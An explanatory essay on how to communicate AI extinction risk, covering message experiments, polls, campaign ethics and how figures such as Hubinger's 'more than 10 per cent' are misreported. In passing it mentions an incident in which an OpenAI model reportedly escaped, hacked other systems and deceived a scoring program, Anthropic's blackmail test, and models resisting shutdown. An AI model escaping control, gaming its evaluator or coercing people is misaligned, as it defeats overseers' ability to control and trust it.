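The third explanation is the self-reference effect, the finding that people remember information better when they relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this finding about memory to what moves people to act, and the evidence for that is mixed. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a climate experiment in which some people read a letter from their own future child. The letter had no meaningfully greater impact than one from a generic person in the future, although personalisation could make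 people more emotional.

There is better evidence that describing a particular victim helps, whoever the victim is. In an experiment reported in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read one of several stories about harm from AI. Every story increased concern, but stories about an identifiable person increased it more than stories built on statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Extinction is hard to describe this way because there are no real victims to write about.

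A simpler explanation is that people think extinction is less likely than job losses, as Americans did in the ABC poll. In an earlier set of studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, the median American put the chance of human extinction from any cause this century at 5 per cent. People thought the chance would have to be around 30 per cent before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. Someone who reasons this way will put jobs first even if they aren't avoiding thoughts of death.

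### What people said after the 2023 statement

The reasons people gave for rejecting the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023 fit this simpler explanation fairly well. Researchers showed the statement to 1,101 Americans and analysed the written reasons of the 342 who disagreed. The most common reason, at 36 per cent, was that other problems mattered more. Another 23 per cent said AI would not cause extinction, and 22 per cent said it was not a threat yet. Only about ten people dismissed the idea as science fiction.

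The "not yet" answers somewhat support the theory about exponential growth. The "other priorities" answers are harder to interpret because the statement compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and a person could object to that comparison and still want strict rules for AI. People also don't always know why they hold an opinion, so someone who is avoiding reminders of their own death is unlikely to say so in a survey.

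In an experiment from the same period, Roniger tested emotions instead of themes, randomly assigning 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article saying that powerful AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of human control. One version was frightening, one was hopeful about the work on solutions, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

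The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. In that group, 9 per cent called the existential risk "extremely high", against 2 per cent in the control group. The article also won the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, and the differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. Average support was highest for the hopeful article, and a summary posted with the results describes hope as the better way to win support for regulation.

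Roniger wrote all three articles and used only one for each emotional tone, so something other than the emotion could explain the differences. Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which matters to anyone who wants them to believe later warnings.

### A British trial with a real petition

The British group Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, has since run a larger randomised trial. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

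This is stronger evidence than the American ranking because people didn't have to compare the messages themselves. But an index doesn't show how large the differences were in practice. Scores of 14 and 100 could mean that one group was indifferent and the other was keen to act, or that the two groups differed only slightly. Over a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is impressive, but the essay gives no separate figures for those who read about extinction.

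The two tests gave similar results for extinction but for little else. Warnings about jobs did best in the American test but came well behind warnings about the environment in the British one. Hundreds of local groups in America were fighting data centres by early 2026, but the American test had no environmental theme, so it couldn't measure how well one would have done.

The essay also compares a London protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people joined the protest in February 2026, while more than 1,800 signed the petition. But signing is much easier than marching, and the protest wasn't only about extinction. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that PauseAI organised it with Pull the Plug, a new group with broader aims, and that marchers also spoke about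 labour, art and democracy. If the turnout was disappointing, the extinction message can't be the only reason. The turnout was also far larger than at PauseAI's protest the previous summer, which drew a few dozen people.

Social Change Lab warned in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that messages which work in an experiment may not work in a real campaign.

### What changed between two rounds of focus groups

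In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious found in dial tests that people could come to take catastrophe seriously after hearing about something that had already happened. Participants turned a dial as they listened to a script to show how they felt about each part. Engagious tested conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in separate groups.

In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In the second round, the script described the Hugging Face break-in instead. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) credits the incident with a "sizable persuasive effect", but several other things also changed between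 the rounds.

| | First round, 28–29 July | Second round, 13 and 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to expect a catastrophe | Warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei | The Hugging Face incident |
| Science fiction | Not openly discussed | The script admitted that the risk sounds like Hollywood |
| Harm to people's minds | "AI is making people dumber" | "AI is dehumanizing" |
| Time since OpenAI's admission | About a week | Three to four weeks |

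Engagious rewrote the script between rounds, so smaller changes of wording may also have mattered. The main change both added a real incident and removed three technology executives, whom conservatives may not have trusted. A script with both the incident and the executives would have helped to separate these explanations. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, publish their dial scores or name the client.

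Still, the result is believable, and it doesn't contradict the American ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues tested single messages nine months before the break-in. Engagious tested a long script that began with jobs, data centres and harm to children, and brought in catastrophe only after the incident. That order is close to what Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, except that the script also mentioned the threat to humanity.

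Participants in the second round took the risk of an AI takeover more seriously than those in the first. They also brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Maximum Overdrive*, a 1986 film about lorries that kill people. They apparently used the films to picture the danger, though Trippenbach and colleagues worry that films make an AI takeover seem like fantasy.

The first round may have produced the most useful finding for campaigners. Whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, people supported all six policies that Engagious put to them, including an emergency "kill switch" for AI and compulsory incident reporting. Conservatives liked these specific measures better than "more regulation". If these results hold more widely, campaigners don't need to convince people that AI could kill everyone before asking them to support such rules.

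### Starting with present harms

Trippenbach and colleagues want to use concern about jobs and children to make AI a higher political priority. A politician who hears from worried parents, translators and nurses might support safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Those rules would apply to a chatbot that encourages suicide, and regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems.

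*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. A coroner found that harmful online content had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. The Act that followed went well beyond content about self-harm, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

Successful precedents are easy to find if one looks only for successes, and some are weaker than they seem. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab writes that the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams in Detroit, after a facial recognition error, became a rallying point for activists who forced cities like San Francisco to ban the technology. But San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, eight months before police arrested Williams in January 2020.

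The plan could also succeed on its own terms and still do nothing about extinction. Parliament might respond to worried parents by setting an age limit for chatbots and go no further. An age limit would have no effect on a system that a company runs only inside its own laboratory. Trippenbach and colleagues accept this danger. They answer that campaigners must keep linking each harm to the need for wider rules, and that without public pressure politicians will not pass even the narrow ones.

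### Does talking about jobs mislead people?

There is also a moral objection. Leahy and Gabe, who want an immediate halt to work on human-level AI, argue that people who hide their beliefs in ways that predictably mislead others are lying, even if every sentence they say is true. They were criticizing people in AI safety who campaign for modest policies while privately wanting much more. Their argument would seem to apply equally to a campaigner who fears extinction but warns the public about job losses instead.

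One reader of the essay *Lying is cowardice, not strategy* replied that it assumes a rule about how people should communicate and calls any breach of it lying. That seems right, because people often leave out their deepest reasons. For example, a councillor who wants a cycle lane because of climate change can tell shopkeepers that it will bring in customers, as long as that is true.

The charge is more serious when people misunderstand what they are supporting. Suppose a campaigner asks a parent to sign a petition for compulsory AI testing "to protect our children". If the proposed law makes companies check whether chatbots encourage self-harm and whether models resist shutdown, the parent gets what the petition promised. If it covers only shutdown and weapons, the campaigner has, even with good motives, tricked the parent.

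Even in the first case, the parent might reasonably want to know who is behind the petition and why. A sentence would be enough: "I also worry that future AI could escape human control, and these tests would help with that." *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* recommends that campaigners go to unions, churches and town halls to work on shared concerns, and that they be open about their own agenda.

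Openness might do less damage than campaigners fear. Engagious' participants supported the policies whatever they thought about catastrophe, and in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, stories about extinction didn't make readers care less about present harms. But neither study tested a campaigner's admission of this kind, and some people would surely find it strange.

### Saying it outright

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, thinks that people who worry about extinction should lead with it. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares argues that listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment, and that if people talk about extinction as though it were a shameful belief, others will treat it as one. Soares also suspects that many experts mistake their own discomfort at saying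 something radical for evidence that the public would react badly.

None of the message tests examined this, because they varied what people read or heard, not how confidently an acquaintance said it. *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, published in December 2026 by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, makes a related suggestion: worried people should tell their friends and families that they are worried, since people take cues from those they trust. A warning that persuades few people in an anonymous survey might persuade many more if it came from a sister who works in computing.

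The book's title presents a disputed prediction as fact. Someone who reads only the cover learns what two people believe but not how much experts disagree. The claim that honesty favours bluntness therefore holds only if the speaker is also blunt about the disagreement.

Soares could reply that a clear statement is easier to challenge than a vague one. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* rightly points out that saying "we can all agree" pressures listeners, while saying what one believes, and why, leaves them free to disagree. At Harvard, Soares spent more time answering objections than giving the talk, and answering objections informs people far better than a book cover does.

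Blunt warnings may also work better with politicians, who can sit through a half-hour briefing, than with people scrolling past an advert. ControlAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, says that more than 100 British parliamentarians support its call for stronger safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*.

The Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, now supports Team Human, a mass campaign with a milder statement that doesn't mention extinction. According to a press release from the center, the campaign launched in October 2026 through online creators. It asks people to sign a statement that AI is "moving faster than our ability to control it" and calls for a global slowdown.

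### The case against a mass campaign

In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that both kinds of campaign could backfire. Movements need a simple demand that stays the same for years, but useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can measure how much the risk of extinction fell last year.

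A movement without a clear measure of success may drift towards whatever its members care about most, such as opposition to technology companies. The London march gives this worry some support. PauseAI wanted a pause, Pull the Plug wanted citizens' assemblies with legal force, and a musician named Andy wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, saw this variety as a strength, because everyone there had concluded that AI should slow down.

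Leicht also fears that organised campaigns will make genuine public concern look fake. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht believes they did so partly because the opposition looked spontaneous. If safety groups had visibly paid for that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturfing (a paid campaign that poses as a popular one).

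But staying quiet is also risky, since technology companies will keep lobbying in the meantime. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. Leicht assumed that a lack of general public support was probably not what held safety policy back. Yet few voters in The Argument's poll ranked AI among their top issues, and politicians can ignore support that won't affect anyone's vote.

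Leicht proposes supporting many narrow groups instead of one movement. Artists could campaign on copyright, workers on automation and young people on child safety, as the youth group Encode has done. These groups would be harder to divert and wouldn't embarrass safety researchers by association.

The honesty problem is worse here. Leicht likes that such groups would give safety policy "cloud cover and political muscle" without being recognisable as mainly about AI safety. An artists' group that sincerely cares about copyright deceives nobody, but if people worried about extinction set one up for that cover, they would be doing the astroturfing Leicht warns against.

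### Persuading and informing

Campaigners try to persuade people to adopt a particular belief or do a particular thing. Informing people means helping them understand enough to decide for themselves, even if they decide against what the speaker wants. *Harnessing the Benefits of Honesty for Individuals, Relationships, and Society* (Le and Chopik, 2025) treats honesty as both avoiding lies and helping others understand the truth.

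Message tests measure whether people find a warning compelling, or would sign something after reading it, but not what they now believe about how likely the danger is or who disputes it. A warning can therefore outperform others because people misunderstood it. First reactions can also be a poor guide to what people think later. Diffusion.Au's *UK AI Compass* tested five policy messages as part of its research on British opinion. Those that offered hope but named nobody responsible for delivering it did well at first, then "collapsed on reflection".

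These tests are useful for choosing a subject and deciding how to present it. A teacher who learns that people follow a story about one person more easily than a table of statistics should probably start with the story. A charity with money for one advert can reasonably choose a subject that people will notice. But how well a claim tests has no bearing on whether it is true, so a warning that extinction is certain would be no more accurate if it persuaded the most people to sign a petition.

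The Engagious script, as the firm summarises it, describes an OpenAI model escaping, hacking others and "engaging in deception" in the Hugging Face incident. Most listeners will think the model deceived people, but the deception METR described was aimed at a scoring program. Explaining this would take one more sentence and might make the story a little less frightening.

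## What do people hear in "a 10 per cent chance of human extinction"?

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade is over. Coxon, 27, had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The copy of the post in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows 24 million views.

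The post contained no percentage, but a day later Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave one. He wrote that AI could kill all humans and said, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

### Who said what, and by when?

News reports soon mixed up the two statements. Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, combined Hubinger's number with Coxon's name and date. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036, so the headline brought the danger forward by about six years. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) correctly attributed the estimate to Hubinger in the article itself, but to Anthropic in a list of key facts above it. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* was more careful, noting that Anthropic had not officially assigned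 any such probability.

Anyone who heard only the percentage would have missed that both researchers were talking about future AI systems, not the chatbots people use now. Hubinger called the risk from current models "low" and was worried about superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that Coxon told CNN "right now there's no risk of extinction".

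On the evening of Hubinger's post, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about the prediction. Hinton said that 10 per cent "seems not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knew how to estimate the probability, according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. Although Hinton was commenting on someone else's number, Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* later listed it as his own estimate, next to those of Hubinger and Soares.

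Hinton's better-known figure, 10 to 20 per cent, has had several meanings. NDTV's *Ex-Google Engineer Warns AI Could Kill Humanity In 10 Years* quotes him giving it as the chance that AI systems "will take over" and calling it "just a wild guess". Okezone's *Ilmuwan Penerima Nobel Beri Peringatan* (2024) gives it as the chance of extinction within three decades. The Austrian newspaper Heute presented it in *Nobelpreisträger schockt* as an 80 to 90 per cent chance that humanity will survive.

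The period an estimate covers matters as much as the outcome. Hinton used to expect the danger in 30 to 50 years and now thinks it could come in ten or fewer, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. A 10 per cent risk spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35 per cent a year, and over ten years it is about 1 per cent a year. Repeating "10 per cent" without the period can therefore hide a threefold difference in annual risk.

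In 2025, Nate Soares put the chance of extinction at 95 per cent or more if the world stays on its present course, with no deadline, according to Зеркало.az's *ИИ уничтожит человечество с вероятностью 95%*. In October 2026, NDTV reported that he put it at "more than 50%" over the next ten years. Soares could consistently believe both, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that he has become more optimistic.

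Older estimates often concern something vaguer than extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the original wording of two, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

| Person | Figure | Outcome | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon, September 2026 | None | AI "could kill us all" | End of the decade |
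| Hubinger, September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Hinton, earlier | 10–20% | AI systems "will take over" | Not stated |
| Soares, October 2026 | More than 50% | Humanity does not have another decade | Within ten years |
| Soares, 2025 | At least 95% | Extinction, if the present course continues | Not stated |
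| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | Not stated |
| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | It "turns out catastrophic" | Not stated |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists p(doom) figures for Hinton, Amodei, Bengio and Roman Yampolskiy, whose figure is 99.9 per cent, but warns that definitions of doom differ. A catastrophe from which civilisation recovers might count as doom under one definition but not under another, so the figures don't reliably show who is most worried.

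The common phrase "a 10 per cent chance that AI could kill all humans" is ambiguous. Taken literally, it means the chance that AI will be *able* to kill everyone, which is higher than the chance that it will do so. Hubinger and Hinton presumably meant the chance that it will. "Will kill" would be clearer, although an editor might worry that it sounds like a firm prediction.

### A rate or a degree of belief?

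When a doctor says that a drug causes nausea in 10 per cent of patients, the figure is a frequency, which means that somebody counted patients and about 10 in every 100 had nausea. Nobody can work out the chance of human extinction this way, because there are no past cases of people building superintelligence to count.

Hubinger's 10 per cent is a degree of belief. Someone who gives an event a 10 per cent chance is as confident that it will happen as they would be of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten without looking. Hubinger is a little more confident of extinction than that. Another person with the same information could choose a different number without making an arithmetical mistake.

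Some of these numbers are still better than others. If a forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance to each of 100 events and about ten of them happen, that is evidence that their 10 per cent estimates are reliable. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, have put the risk of extinction from AI at about a tenth of specialists' estimates. But nobody could check the forecasts if extinction happened, and a good record on elections and oil prices may not make someone good at predicting an unprecedented event.

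The two kinds of percentage look the same, and people mostly meet the kind based on past records, in medicine, insurance and sport. A subheading in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* calls the risk slightly less than the New York Jets' chances of reaching the 2026 playoffs. The joke gives a fair idea of the size of the number, but bookmakers can base their odds on decades of American football results, and Hubinger has no earlier human extinctions on which to base his estimate.

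Campaigners sometimes ask whether anyone would board a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The comparison makes the stakes clear, but it also suggests that the figure comes from engineering tests. A listener who later learns that it was one person's judgement may feel cheated, even if the judgement was sensible.

People misread percentages even when the underlying data are good. In a survey published in 2005, Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what "a 30 per cent chance of rain tomorrow" means. The correct meaning is that rain falls on about three in ten days with that forecast. A majority chose this meaning only in New York. People in the four European cities thought it the least suitable of three options. Their favourite was that it would rain for 30 per cent of the time, and their second choice was that it would rain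 over 30 per cent of the area.

Each group had supplied its own answer to the question "30 per cent of what?" Gigerenzer has also described a New Yorker who took the forecast to mean that three meteorologists in ten expected rain. Someone who made the same mistake about AI would hear "a 10 per cent chance of extinction" as "one expert in ten expects extinction". These are different claims, because every expert could put the chance at 10 per cent without any of them expecting extinction.

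Professional forecasters can make this mistake too. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts what share of their fellow panellists would say, in 2030, that progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23 per cent. The institute first reported this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after critics objected, according to comments on *Introducing LEAP: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

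Some people might take the figure to mean 10 per cent of humanity. The mistake would be easy to make because the same institute has also asked about a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of the world's population, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports. A writer covering both questions in one article should probably write "one in every ten people" for the deaths and use a percentage only for the probability.

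### What do AI researchers say when asked for a number?

A few well-known people can't show what the field thinks, because those who speak up may be unusually worried or unusually free to talk. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, and that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10 per cent or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented.

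In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, emailed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15 per cent. Different people saw different versions of the extinction question.

| What the question asked about | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | 5% | 16.2% |
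| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run effect of AI that beats people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | 5% | 9.0% |

The third answer should not be higher than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. The difference between the means, about three points, is too large to attribute to chance. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. Even people who work with probabilities every day don't seem to have a fixed p(doom) that a survey can measure.

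Researchers asked only about the next 100 years gave almost the same answers as those given no time limit. They may believe that any danger would come within a century, or they may have chosen a number that felt right for "small but serious" and paid little attention to the dates. The public may also pay little attention to dates, since earlier ones generally didn't make people more concerned in Menon and Zhang's experiment on job losses.

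The gap between the median and the mean also gives writers a choice of headlines. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 20, 45 and 70 per cent. A reporter could accurately write that the typical researcher says 5 per cent (the median), that researchers say 16 per cent on average, or that 40 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance. In the real survey, the share who gave at least 10 per cent ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent depending on the question, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

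AI Impacts has since repeated the survey, and the median answer to the general question doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers answered in December 2024, although the results came out only in September 2026, during the excitement over Coxon. The answers therefore can't reflect the Hugging Face break-in, which happened later.

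"Doubled" overstates the change. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent, and a few changed answers near the middle can move a median a lot, as they did at Harvard. Across all versions of the question, 51 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent.

About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for the newer survey replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after it removed those invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found participants. Field's results on unfamiliar safety concepts also suggest that publishing at a conference doesn't make someone an expert on this danger.

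In a smaller survey in October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers to rate in words, not percentages, how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent found it very plausible, 33.3 per cent somewhat plausible and 7.8 per cent not plausible at all. These results can't be converted into a p(doom), because a researcher could find it very plausible that AI will pose a major risk and still think people will probably deal with it.

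### When a chatbot gives the number

People can now ask a language model how likely human extinction is. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave 241 models the general question from the 2023 survey. Their median answer was 10 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent for the models and from 0 to 70 per cent for the human researchers.

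Kauk thinks that when three chatbots each answer about 10 per cent, their answers are unlikely to be independent, though the person asking may feel that three advisers agree. The models learned from much the same text, including published surveys, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to experts, forecasts or polls. Their answers are probably closer to an average of what people have written than to new evidence about AI.

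Estimates rose with the model's price, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive. Kauk uses price as a rough stand-in for ability and considers whether more capable models know more about what AI can do, but the data can't show this. The narrowness of the range matters more for the public, because a chatbot that answers "about 10 per cent" makes a question on which experts are deeply divided look nearly settled.

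### What numbers and words do to readers

Ten per cent can sound small or large, depending on what is at stake. Most people would go for a picnic despite a 10 per cent chance of rain, but few would let a child play a game with a 10 per cent chance of death. Hubinger's figure is also below the roughly 30 per cent at which people in the earlier study would have made preventing extinction society's highest priority. An editorial in The Indian Express, *AI can kill humanity in a decade?*, described a similar indifference, in which AI "just needs to get in line" after nuclear weapons and melting glaciers.

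People's reactions also depend on whether a writer gives the chance of death or of survival. In 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people, including doctors, to choose between two treatments for lung cancer. Fewer chose surgery when they read that 10 in 100 patients died during it than when they read that 90 in 100 lived through it. Heute's "80 to 90 per cent" chance of survival and Hinton's "10 to 20 per cent" contain the same information, but readers may well react to them differently. Writers should give both figures when they have room.

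The way a question asks for a probability can greatly change the answer. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median chance of human extinction by 2100 of 5 per cent, or 1 in 20. Others saw examples of how likely various events are and answered in the form "1 in X". According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, their median was 750,000 times lower, or about 1 in 15 million.

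The survey changed both the format and the examples, so it doesn't show which mattered. On a percentage scale, 1 per cent looks like the smallest sensible answer, and few people think of typing 0.00001. But the examples of very rare events may also have pulled people towards very small numbers. Either way, most of these respondents can't have had a firm figure in mind. The AI Impacts surveys also asked for percentages, so some researchers who answered "1 per cent" may have meant something much smaller.

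People also misunderstand probabilities expressed in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, uses "likely" for a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very unlikely" for one of at most 10 per cent. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues tested these terms on members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers understood them as closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought readers closer to the intended meaning and helped them distinguish between the terms, but it did not eliminate the misunderstanding.

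On the climate panel's scale, an event with a 10 per cent chance counts as "very unlikely". A company spokesperson could call a danger "very unlikely" while a colleague called it terrifying, and both would be correct. The phrase's tone would calm readers, but they would probably imagine a chance well above 10 per cent, because they interpret "very unlikely" as closer to 50 per cent than the scale does.

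In five experiments that Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020, telling people that a number was uncertain only slightly reduced their trust in the number and its source. The experiments tested a common worry among experts, that people will stop trusting them if they admit how unsure they are. They involved 5,780 people, and one ran on the BBC News website. The researchers added uncertainty to facts such as unemployment figures, and people noticed it. Vague verbal statements that a figure was uncertain reduced trust more than a numerical range did.

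This is encouraging for anyone who wants to write "between 0 and 70 per cent" instead of "experts aren't sure", but AI is a harder case. A range for unemployment reflects imperfect measurement of a true value, while the range for extinction reflects disagreement among experts. A reader could reasonably take a range that wide to mean that nobody knows. That would not be a failure of communication, since Hinton and many others say much the same.

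### Rewriting a bare "10 per cent"

Suppose a local newspaper wants to print "There is a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI." The sentence sounds like a finding. A better version can keep the number and add the missing information.

| Missing part | What to add |
|---|---|
| Whose judgement | Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, speaking personally |
| Outcome | AI kills everyone, which is narrower than a catastrophe or a takeover |
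| Period | The ten years to 2036 |
| Basis | An argument about future self-improving AI, not a count of past cases |
| Spread | About half of AI researchers put the chance of a broader set of outcomes below 10 per cent, and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more |

The result might read:

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone by 2036. Hubinger is worried about future systems that improve themselves, and says Anthropic does not yet have a plan for keeping them under control. The figure is a personal judgement, not a rate worked out from past cases. A 2024 survey asked researchers about the chance of either extinction or a permanent loss of human power, with no ten-year limit. About half put it below 10 per cent, and a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more.

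This version is about ten times as long as the original, so it won't fit in a headline, and some readers will stop before they reach the survey. If there is room for only one sentence, the most important details are whose estimate it is, the period it covers and the disagreement among experts: "An Anthropic safety researcher puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent, but experts' estimates vary enormously."

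The longer version is still weak on the basis for the estimate. Hubinger did not explain how AI would cause extinction, according to MyJoyOnline's *Anthropic researcher believes more than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*, a reprint of a BBC report. Readers therefore can't check the steps, each with its own conditions, that lead from an AI improving itself to everyone's death. A newspaper could ask Hubinger for those steps, but it should not fill them in from a film or another expert's scenario.

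### Is a number better than "could"?

Some people would leave the number out. Hinton has said both that it would be "very foolish" to put the risk at 1 per cent and that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. If nobody can estimate the risk, a figure such as 10 per cent may make a feeling look like a measurement. The changing answers in the AI Impacts surveys and the 750,000-fold gap both support this objection.

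Hinton seems to use the number mainly for emphasis. In October 2026, he explained that it conveys both that extinction is a serious possibility and that people will probably be fine if they do the right things, according to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*. Headlines rarely include the second point. A writer could report both points in words, without the number, and lose very little.

But "could" is worse for most purposes. An asteroid could kill everyone next year, and so could a nuclear war, but the word doesn't show that one is far more likely than the other. Coxon's sentence about the end of the decade fits a chance of one in a million as well as nine in ten. Readers have to guess the probability, and the research on climate reports suggests that their guesses will differ from what the speaker meant.

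Impressive adjectives don't make a risk much clearer. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, said in September that there was a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Some readers will take "meaningful" to mean 2 per cent and others 40. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives Christiano's earlier p(doom) as 46 per cent, though that figure may be for a different outcome and a longer period. If Christiano had a rough range in mind in September, giving it would have been more useful than saying "meaningful".

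A number also gives critics a specific claim to dispute. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible and objects to their "unwarranted certainty". That is a fair complaint about the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but much less fair to an estimate of slightly more than 10 per cent, which leaves a nearly 90 per cent chance that AI does not kill everyone in that time. If Klainerman had heard only that AI "could kill us all", he could not have told whether the speaker was confident that it would or worried that it might.

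The more serious objection in Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, is to the basis for the estimate. Klainerman accepts that AI systems can already improve parts of their own software, but argues that they do so under human direction and towards goals that people set, which doesn't show that they could keep accelerating on their own. Hubinger thinks self-improvement is arriving faster than Anthropic expected. Someone persuaded by Klainerman should put the risk well below 10 per cent, and someone persuaded by Hubinger might put it above that. A listener who hears only the percentage can't take part in that disagreement.

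## How can a risk claim that begins with "if" be explained?

Hubinger and Klainerman disagree about whether AI systems could keep improving themselves without people directing them, which is the "if" in the risk claim. A conditional claim applies only when its condition is met, but people tend to drop the condition when they repeat the claim, as some newspapers did with Anthropic's blackmail test. Forecasts are harder to repeat accurately than test results because they often have several conditions, each with its own probability.

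### Three numbers from one forecast

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Mathematicians write it with a vertical bar, which they read aloud as "given":

P(B | A) = P(A and B) ÷ P(A)

The probability of B if A happens is the share of cases where A happens in which B happens too. Few people break a leg in a given winter, but the share is higher among those who go skiing.

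Imagine a forecaster who holds the following beliefs about AI. The numbers are invented.

- There is a 50 per cent chance that companies build very capable AI by 2040.
- If they build it, there is a 30 per cent chance that it is misaligned.
- If they build it and it is misaligned, there is a 20 per cent chance that a catastrophe follows.

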